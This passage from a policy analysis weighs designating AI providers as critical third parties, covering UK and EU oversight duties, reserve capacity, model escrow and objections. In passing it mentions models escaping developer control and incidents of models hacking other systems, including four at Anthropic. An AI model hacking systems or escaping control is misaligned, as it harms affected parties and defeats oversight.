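A score makes its assumptions visible, so Larkfield could recalculate its result, challenge a wrong figure and see what would lower its score. But scoring requires comparable data from every sector, and reporting scores to decimal places can make guesses look like measurements.

Thresholds need less precise data than a score does. A supervisor who knows only that a supplier reaches between 20% and 40% of hospitals can be sure that it passes a 10% test. The drawback is that suppliers just above and just below 10% are treated differently despite having nearly the same reach. Requiring firms to pass every test also excludes those that are dangerous in only one way.

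Judgement suits unusual cases such as Orrin, where the danger lies partly in a website that the developer doesn't run. But an authority can only judge the firms it knows about, and its approach can change with its membership. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council replaced its 2019 guidance in 2023, and its latest proposal would largely restore the 2019 version, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). A company could therefore face its third set of rules in seven years without changing its business.

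A regulator starting now could combine the three approaches by shortlisting every provider that passes a threshold for outages or bad updates in any one sector, scoring those providers to decide whom to examine first, and then making a reasoned decision about each. It should also be able to add a firm that missed the shortlist, which EU supervisors can't do. The Basel Committee keeps a set of extra indicators to support such exceptions, which can be rare in banking because the figures are good. Exceptions would probably be common for AI providers in the first few years, so the regulator would need to record its reasons each time to avoid a challenge like the one MetLife won.

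### Which premises carry over from banking

| Premise behind bank scoring | Does it hold for AI providers? |
|---|---|
| A firm ignores some of the damage its failure would do to others | Yes |
| Regulators can judge harm separately from the chance of failure | For accidents, but less so for deliberate attacks |
| A large sample stands in for the whole industry | No, but a regulator can use a sector's critical functions as the total |
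| One unit, the euro, makes every firm's figures comparable | Only within a sector, and only if operators define functions in the same way |
| Each category is a rough sign of the same harm, so averaging is reasonable | No, because reach and the stuck share multiply |
| Every firm files the same compulsory figures | Not yet |
| The banking group is the right unit | For insolvency and withdrawal, but not for outages or bad updates |
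| Failure means insolvency | No |
| Extra capital is a suitable remedy | Only for insolvency |

The first premise is the reason to designate any firm, and it applies well to AI providers. A provider that loses a day's revenue in an outage doesn't pay for the backlog at its customers' customers. Nagaraj and Lee show in a simple model that firms connected in this way spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall is larger when trouble at the firm would spread further.

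AI regulators, like bank regulators, would have trouble measuring substitutability. *Derivatives Holdings and Systemic Risk in the U.S. Banking Sector* (2022) suggests that few studies have measured how substitutability affects systemic risk, partly because good proxies for it are hard to define. It could be easier to assess for AI than for banking, because a hospital can rehearse working without a model, while there is no way to rehearse the loss of a bank like JPMorgan.

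The premise that failure means insolvency fits AI providers worst, since no one could have predicted the Fable 5 withdrawal from Anthropic's balance sheet. Claims Journal reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to the US government's interventions in the summer of 2026 as excessive for the safety issues involved. Even a provider that wants to keep supplying its customers may therefore be unable to.

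Nagaraj and Lee explain why nothing quite like capital exists for AI failures. A bank's losses and its capital are both measured in money, so a euro of capital can cover a euro of loss from any part of the business. Safeguards on an AI system are not interchangeable in this way, since extra staff to review payments can't undo a faulty software update. Money can also make good a loss after it happens, but no reserve can retrieve stolen patient records. Capital surcharges have critics even in banking, where *Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs fail to control systemic risk* (2016) argues from simulations that they would have to be larger than Basel's to have a measurable effect on systemic risk.

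Capital requirements also explain why banks need such precise scores, since a single point at the edge of a bucket can change a bank's requirement by billions of euros. If every designated AI provider had the same duties, the regulator would only need to determine whether each provider was above or below a threshold. With a threshold of 10% of a sector's critical functions, a rough estimate would be enough to designate a provider whose failure would stop between 25% and 35% of them. Provider A's range of 7% to 18% includes the threshold, so the regulator would need better data on A before deciding.

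## What designation would require, and the objections to it

A technology supplier on the UK or EU list has to show regulators how it would keep its service running and tell them when something goes wrong, but it does not have to hold more capital, as a bank on the FSB's list does. The supplier duties already apply to the cloud companies that host AI models, and they would apply to a developer such as Larkfield if it were designated.

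### The UK's duties

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2024) sets six fundamental rules for a designated supplier, which must:

- conduct its business with integrity
- use due skill, care and diligence
- act prudently
- have effective risk strategies and risk management systems
- organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively
- be open and cooperative with regulators, and disclose anything they would reasonably expect to know.

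The duty of openness covers everything the supplier sells to financial firms, while the other five duties cover only its "systemic" services, those whose failure could threaten the financial system or confidence in it.

Eight more detailed requirements also apply to the systemic services. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because no AI developer has yet had to comply.

| Requirement | What the supplier must do | What it could mean for an AI developer |
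|---|---|---|
| Governance | Appoint qualified people as the regulators' point of contact | Someone to ring during an outage |
| Risk management | Monitor risks and learn from incidents | Track attacks on its models |
| Supply chain | Manage risks from its own suppliers | Know what happens if a cloud or chip lessor fails |
| Technology and cyber resilience | Take reasonable steps to keep its technology resilient | Protect the weights and the release system |
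| Change management | Assess, test and approve each change before making it | Test every new model version |
| Mapping | Document the people, technology and suppliers behind each service, and how they connect | List everything the model needs in order to run |
| Incident management | Set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and write a plan for incidents | Commit to, say, recovery within four hours |
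| Termination | Prepare for an orderly end or transfer of the service | Help banks move when it retires a model |

A supplier must submit an interim self-assessment of its compliance within three months of designation, and then an assessment every year. It has twelve months to complete the map, write the incident plan and rehearse it with a representative sample of its financial customers. It must repeat the rehearsal at least every two years and regularly test whether it could stay within its disruption limit in a severe but plausible crisis. Customers receive the test results and a redacted copy of the annual assessment.

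The supplier must report a serious incident to regulators and affected firms "as soon as is practicable", with no fixed deadline. It must report again when the situation changes significantly and after it has resolved the incident. The final report gives the root causes, if known, and the chance of a repeat. The definition of disruption includes a service "not performing as intended", so a corrupted model would count even if it answered every request promptly, though a supplier can only report corruption that it has noticed.

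Suppliers had the most trouble with the disruption limit when the regulators consulted on the rules. Several pointed out that a supplier may not know which of a bank's services depend on it, or how long the bank could manage without them. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators let each supplier choose its own measures, provided that at least one is a length of time. A time limit alone would not cover wrong answers from a model, so a developer could add a second limit, such as a drop in accuracy of no more than one percentage point on a fixed set of test payments.

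The supply chain requirement lets regulators indirectly reach developers they have not designated. A designated supplier must take reasonable steps to ensure that the suppliers essential to its systemic services cooperate and give regulators relevant information. If Amazon's hosting of models counted as a systemic service and Anthropic's part in it were essential, Amazon would have to press Anthropic to answer the regulators' questions.

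### Sanctions, and what regulators cannot do

UK regulators can demand information from a supplier, inspect it and direct it to take particular steps. If it doesn't comply, they can censure it publicly, attach conditions to its services, or stop it from serving financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster. These powers don't include fines, which leaves a large gap between public censure and a ban. Banning a provider that hundreds of banks rely on would cause the disruption the regulators want to prevent. Barring it from taking new customers would be a more credible threat.

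Regulators also cannot hold the supplier's executives personally responsible, as they can with senior managers at banks. Two respondents to the consultation asked for this, but the relevant part of the Act doesn't extend to suppliers. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* quotes the firm's Angus McFadyen, who describes designated suppliers as "under oversight, not supervision".

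Under the EU's DORA, one of the three financial supervisory authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. It can request documents, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations, for example on security updates or risky subcontractors. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. The penalty can begin only after at least 30 days' warning and can last no more than six months. For a developer with €36.5 billion of annual turnover, the maximum is €1 million a day and about €180 million in total, or half a percent of annual turnover.

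The EU can only make recommendations on resilience, and its fines for obstruction do not apply to a supplier that merely ignores one. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal, and the overseer can publicise a poor explanation. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend or end their use of the service. The UK has binding rules on resilience but no fines.

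### Who pays for oversight

DORA's overseers recover their costs from the suppliers they oversee, in proportion to turnover. The UK has not settled how to recover its costs. On 24 November 2026 UK regulators asked for views on the principles for charging and on the base, structure and calculation of fees, with responses due by 19 January 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). They have also asked designated suppliers, and firms that think they may be designated, how much they earn from systemic services.

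Suppose oversight of the nine designated suppliers costs £9 million a year. Equal fees of £1 million each would be trivial for Amazon and perhaps painful for Form3. Fees based on income would be fairer to small firms, but a developer that sells through other companies could pay too little. Larkfield earns less from the 400 banks that use a cloud company's copy of its model than from direct customers, but checking its updates is just as much work.

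Industry funding may also weaken a regulator's independence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an industry-funded AI evaluator with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms whose debt they rated. The comparison is weaker for a regulator funded by compulsory fees than for an evaluator that firms choose, because a designated supplier can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

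### What would stand in for a capital surcharge

Capital absorbs a bank's losses, but no single reserve could cover all four kinds of failure at an AI provider. A regulator could instead set a separate duty for each. The costs that follow are invented to give a sense of scale, and they assume that Larkfield spends €2 billion a year on computing for its customers, a tenth of it on critical functions.

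| Failure | Matching duty | Rough cost to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Reserve capacity for critical functions at a separate site | €200 million a year if the chips stand idle, far less if they do other work |
| Compromise | Secure weights and updates, fixed versions, and checks of new versions against old ones | €2 million a year to recheck 1% of critical work, plus staff |
| Withdrawal | Long notice before retiring or changing a model | Mostly staff to maintain old versions |
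| Insolvency | A funded wind-down plan, with weights in escrow | €100 million set aside, or about €5 million a year in lost interest at 5% |

**Reserve capacity.** Larkfield would keep enough chips for its critical customers in a data centre that shares no power, network or control software with its main one. The chips could train new models and switch to serving customers in an emergency. If Larkfield needed them for 72 hours a year, it would lose under 1% of their output, worth about €1.6 million. But in every emergency, the training run would have to stop cleanly and the customer-facing model would have to load before the shortest deadline, which is two hours for some banks. Larkfield would also have to label critical requests in advance so that other requests didn't fill the reserve.

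Providers could share reserves, as electricity companies do. Suppose three providers have critical loads of 4, 3 and 2 units. If each covers only its own load, they need 9 units of reserve in total. If they cover one another, they need only 4.5, held as 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 respectively, because whichever provider fails, the other two can carry its critical load. This works only if customers have already tested their work on another provider's model and two providers don't fail together. A shared cloud makes joint failure more likely.

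The regulator could also base the reserve on how many customers couldn't switch providers in time. Of Larkfield's 200 direct bank customers, 124 couldn't. If Larkfield helped 60 of those 124 set up a tested standby, its reserve requirement would fall by almost half. A provider would then benefit from making itself easier to leave, much as a bank benefits from lowering its score.

At a minimum, two people should approve each release, and each server should check a digital signature before loading the model. These checks make it much harder to swap the model file after testing, but they don't help if an attacker corrupted the model during training.

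A fixed version lets a bank stay on a model it has tested until it has tested the next one. If Larkfield released a version every two months and supported each for 18 months, nine would be live at once. The hardware would cost little, since keeping all nine loaded, at eight chips per version at each of two sites, takes only 144 chips, though busy versions need more. The main burden is fixing security flaws in nine versions instead of one. A bank that stays on an old version also keeps its known weaknesses, so an emergency repair would have to override the freeze.

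Testing before release wouldn't catch an update like the one that let the thieves' payments through, but rerunning some live payments through the previous version might. Suppose thieves send ten such payments a day through each bank, and each bank rechecks a random 1% of its payments. A single bank would have an even chance of sampling at least one bad payment within a week. Across all 600 banks, about 60 bad payments would appear in the samples on the first day, and the old version would usually flag them. Someone would have to pool the results, which no single bank can do. Banks would also have to review ordinary disagreements between the versions. If each bank rechecked 100 payments a day and the versions disagreed on 2% of them, it would have two a day to review.

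A year's notice before a provider retires a model would be reasonable for critical users, since an unprepared bank needs more than eight weeks to switch and the Pentagon took about seven months. A government order to cut off users is harder to handle. With a verified list of critical users, a provider could cut off only those covered by a narrow order, instead of cutting off everybody as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The list wouldn't protect a British hospital from an American order that covered all foreigners.

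**Wind-down and escrow.** Larkfield would have to set aside enough money to run its critical services for six months after insolvency, in an account its other creditors couldn't touch. It would also need agreements that stop its cloud company from switching off the machines over unpaid bills. The reserve could be large for a developer with cloud bills like Anthropic's, though only part of its rented capacity would serve critical users.

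Escrow means that a trusted third party holds something and releases it only under agreed conditions. Companies already do this with the source code of software they depend on. For a model, the escrow agent would need the weights, the software that runs them, and instructions, and should prove once a year that it can start the model on rented chips. Storing a few thousand gigabytes costs almost nothing, but the copy gives thieves a second target. The agent could encrypt it and divide the key among five organisations, so that any three together could open it. Escrow is much better suited to a provider's insolvency than to a government order, since export controls could well stop the agent from releasing the weights abroad.

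### What frontier developers already owe in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

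Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. An outage doesn't qualify, even if it disrupts many hospitals. Tampering with a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, so the corrupted update that cost 600 banks £24 million a day would probably not be reportable.

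The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control: internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording on models that hack other systems to a series of such incidents, including four at Anthropic.

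The White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the AI developers' safety commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reports that the companies don't have to publish their audit results. The pact's text mentions possible future laws, but Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation.

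| Duty | State laws | White House Accord | UK designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Have an outside audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Yes | Regulators can require an expert's report |
| Report a serious outage | No | No | Yes |
| Test ability to recover within a set limit | No | No | Yes |
| Plan for an orderly end to the service | No | No | Yes |
| Possible sanction | Fines | None | Censure, conditions or a ban |

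The American measures mainly address what a model might do, and barely address what happens to a water company when a model stops working. They also don't cover Fenwick, the invented control-room specialist, whose model is far too small to qualify. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a proposal with the same gap in July 2026. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under his plan, an industry-funded body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities up to 30 days before release.

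### The argument for designation

The case for designating AI providers rests on five premises:

- **Spread:** the failure of some providers would stop or corrupt critical functions at many operators at once.
- **Incentive:** those providers bear only a small part of the harm, so they spend too little on preventing it.
- **Limits of self-help:** operators can't close the gap by themselves.
- **Identification:** an authority can find these providers with reasonable accuracy.
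- **Net benefit:** the duties would prevent more harm than they cause.

Someone might object that the premise about spread is premature, because no recorded failure of an AI provider has stopped a hospital or a payment system. That is a fair reason to keep duties light for now. But the UK designation process usually takes about six months, and a supplier then has another 12 months to finish its map and incident plan. If an authority waits until the danger is obvious, the protections will take about 18 more months to put in place.

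One objection to the premise about incentives is that courts could make providers pay for the harm they cause. Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Liability would help if injured parties could reliably recover all their losses. But contracts often cap what a supplier owes its customer, a shop that lost money because a model from its bank's vendor failed may have nobody it can successfully sue, and a bankrupt developer couldn't pay even if a claim succeeded.

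### An implied promise of rescue

Much of the criticism is about whether designation would do more good than harm, and the most familiar objection comes from banking. If a government names a firm as too important to fail, lenders may expect a rescue and offer it lower interest rates. The firm can then take bigger risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. An AI developer that borrowed €20 billion at a rate 0.3 percentage points lower would save €60 million a year, enough to give it an edge over rivals.

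There is good evidence that lenders behave this way towards large banks. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014 estimated that implied government backing had recently been worth up to $70 billion a year to big US banks and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. But the advantage existed before anyone published a list of systemically important banks, so these sums reflect size and past rescues more than designation.

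In *The Perennial Challenge to Counter Too-Big-to-Fail in Banking* (2015), Sebastian Moenninghoff, Steven Ongena and Axel Wieandt tried to separate the effect of designation from that of the duties attached to it. They studied how share prices reacted to announcements about the new rules for systemically important banks. The rules lowered the value of the affected banks, but official designation partly offset the loss. Investors seem to have thought designation had some benefit, but less than the cost of the duties.

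Funding costs moved the other way in the United States. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, used 42 statistical models to compare bond costs at large and small banks. All of them showed large banks paying less in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, after the first list of global banks, more than half showed large banks paying more than smaller ones with similar credit risk. The study can't isolate the list's effect, because Congress had also made rescues harder in 2010 and markets had calmed. It does show that designation need not make funding cheaper if the government has a believable way to let the firm fail.

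An AI provider's wind-down plan would have to keep the service running for the few months customers need, but it would not have to protect shareholders. If the plan includes dedicated funding and an administrator who can run the model, a government can let the company fail without cutting off its users. Without such a plan, lenders could reasonably expect a rescue whether or not the firm is designated.

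### How banks changed after designation

*G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on bank behaviour. It compares how designated and non-designated banks changed after scoring began, using Basel Committee data on 126 banks in 22 countries from 2010 to 2022.

| Measure | What happened at designated banks |
|---|---|
| Average score, 2013–2022 | Fell about 5%, while other banks' rose 2.6% |
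| Assets with no observable market price | Fell by 1.3 percentage points of total exposures, relative to other banks |
| Securities | Fell by 7 points, relative to other banks |
| Liquid securities | Rose by 3.6 points, relative to other banks |
| Cross-border claims | Rose by 5.8 points, relative to other banks |
| Size | No sign of slower growth than at other banks |

Designated banks mostly cut back the activities that were easiest to change, and their cross-border business grew. Total exposures at both groups grew by 35% between 2018 and 2022. If the totals used in the formula had stayed at their 2013 level, the designated banks' average score would have fallen at first and then risen above where it started. But Libertucci and colleagues also found that these banks grew more slowly than the world economy and the wider financial sector. They warned that year-end window-dressing may cause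 the figures to understate the true levels.

AI providers would probably respond in a similar way, changing whatever the duty is based on while continuing to grow. That would be welcome if the duty were based on how many customers could not easily switch providers, but useless if it were based on something a provider could easily change, such as how many of its contracts use the word "critical".

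### Entrenching the largest firms

Designation might also protect big providers from competition. Suppose compliance costs €20 million a year whatever the firm's size. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of €10 billion, but 20% for a specialist like Fenwick with €100 million. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, prepared on the assumption that it would be designated, which a small firm can rarely afford to do. Hospitals may also see designation as a mark of quality and avoid suppliers without it.

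Evidence from banking gives this objection some support. Libertucci and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found less profitable designated banks reduced their systemic footprint while more profitable ones did not. Tougher requirements could therefore widen the gap between them and concentrate the industry further.

Some of the damage from designation is avoidable. The UK rules require strategies and systems in proportion to a supplier's scale and complexity, and prohibit suppliers from presenting designation as an endorsement. A start-up below the threshold has no duties, so the burden falls first on its designated competitors. However, a growing firm might turn away hospitals to avoid crossing the threshold. Duties that rise gradually with the number of customers who can't easily switch providers would weaken that incentive.

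### A target list for attackers

Attackers could use a published list to identify the firms that matter most. The list would reveal little about the largest providers, since it is well known that banks use Amazon and Microsoft. It would reveal much more about Fenwick, which most attackers have never heard of. The US and Australia keep their lists of critical companies or systems private for this reason, but if the list is secret, Fenwick's customers won't know that they share a weakness.

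The detailed records are more sensitive than the names of designated suppliers. A supplier's map shows which components would bring down the whole service if they failed. UK regulators declined to make suppliers share their incident plans with customers, partly because the plans may contain confidential information. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a US evaluation body with access to unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage, and propose separate tiers of disclosure from the start. The same approach would suit a designating authority, which could publish the names, keep its assessments confidential, and have inspectors read the maps only on the supplier's premises.

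This objection raises the cost of designation without defeating the premise on identification.

### Providers based abroad

The leading AI developers are mostly American, but a British or European authority has leverage over them because it can control access to its own market. The UK rules cover services wherever the supplier carries them out, and regulators can apply them to suppliers based overseas, according to JD Supra's *UK Regulators Publish Final Rules for Critical Third Parties*. A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties* adds that the supplier must give a UK address for official documents. Under DORA, financial firms may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of designation.

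These powers work best when the provider wants to stay, and they can't overcome a conflict between governments. If Washington ordered a developer to cut off foreign users and London required twelve months' notice, the developer would obey Washington. Only an agreement between the governments to spare critical functions, or a fallback that operators control, would solve this problem.

### Operators who relax their own precautions

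Designation could also weaken users' defences, even though UK banks remain fully responsible for managing their own suppliers. If a bank has a 2% chance each year of a long outage that would cost it £10 million, its expected annual loss is £200,000, so a standby model that costs £150,000 a year is worth buying. If designation halves the chance of an outage, the expected loss falls to £100,000, and the bank would sensibly cancel the standby.

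The bank saves £50,000 a year. But if a long outage would also cost its customers £30 million, their expected loss rises from zero to £300,000 a year, so making providers safer has left the public worse off.

A regulator can prevent this by setting operators' recovery duties without regard to the provider's record. A bank, for example, would have to demonstrate in a rehearsal that it can restore fraud screening within its deadline, even if its provider has never failed. These rehearsals matter more as designation prevents more outages, because operators get less practice from real ones.

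### Leaving every duty with the operators

If operators need fallbacks anyway, a regulator could put all the duties on them instead of designating AI providers. This alternative assumes that operators can protect themselves, contrary to the premise behind designation. Its advantages are that operators know which of their functions are critical, and that their supervisors already have authority over them and can act fast. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, PYMNTS reports, and it needed no power over any AI developer to do so.

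Requiring operators to keep a working fallback would not need a list of designated providers. Providers would have no threshold to avoid, no listing would imply a rescue, and there would be no dispute about whether Fenwick or Orrin qualifies. A working fallback also protects against any outage, insolvency or withdrawal, including one ordered by a foreign government that the provider could not refuse. Providers would face pressure too, because operators would prefer those that offer fixed versions and easy exits. From 18 March 2027, larger UK financial firms will have to submit annual registers of their important suppliers, so regulators there could see many of the dependencies without designating any provider.

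This covers most of what designation would achieve for outages and withdrawal. It fails where the solution needs information or authority that no operator has. No bank can tell whether hundreds of others plan to move to the same rival. A small hospital can't negotiate a year's notice with a developer worth a trillion dollars, especially when it gets the model through a vendor that chose it. If 600 banks each spent €50,000 a year checking Larkfield's security, they would spend €30 million on much the same questionnaire. One thorough inspection might cost €2 million and include the release system itself.

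Relying on operators instead of designating providers is hardest to defend when a provider's systems have been compromised. Operators can compare outputs and keep a second model ready, but they can't see who approved the last update or whether an attacker had access to the weights. Unless the provider agrees to outside inspection, only an authority with power over it can check.
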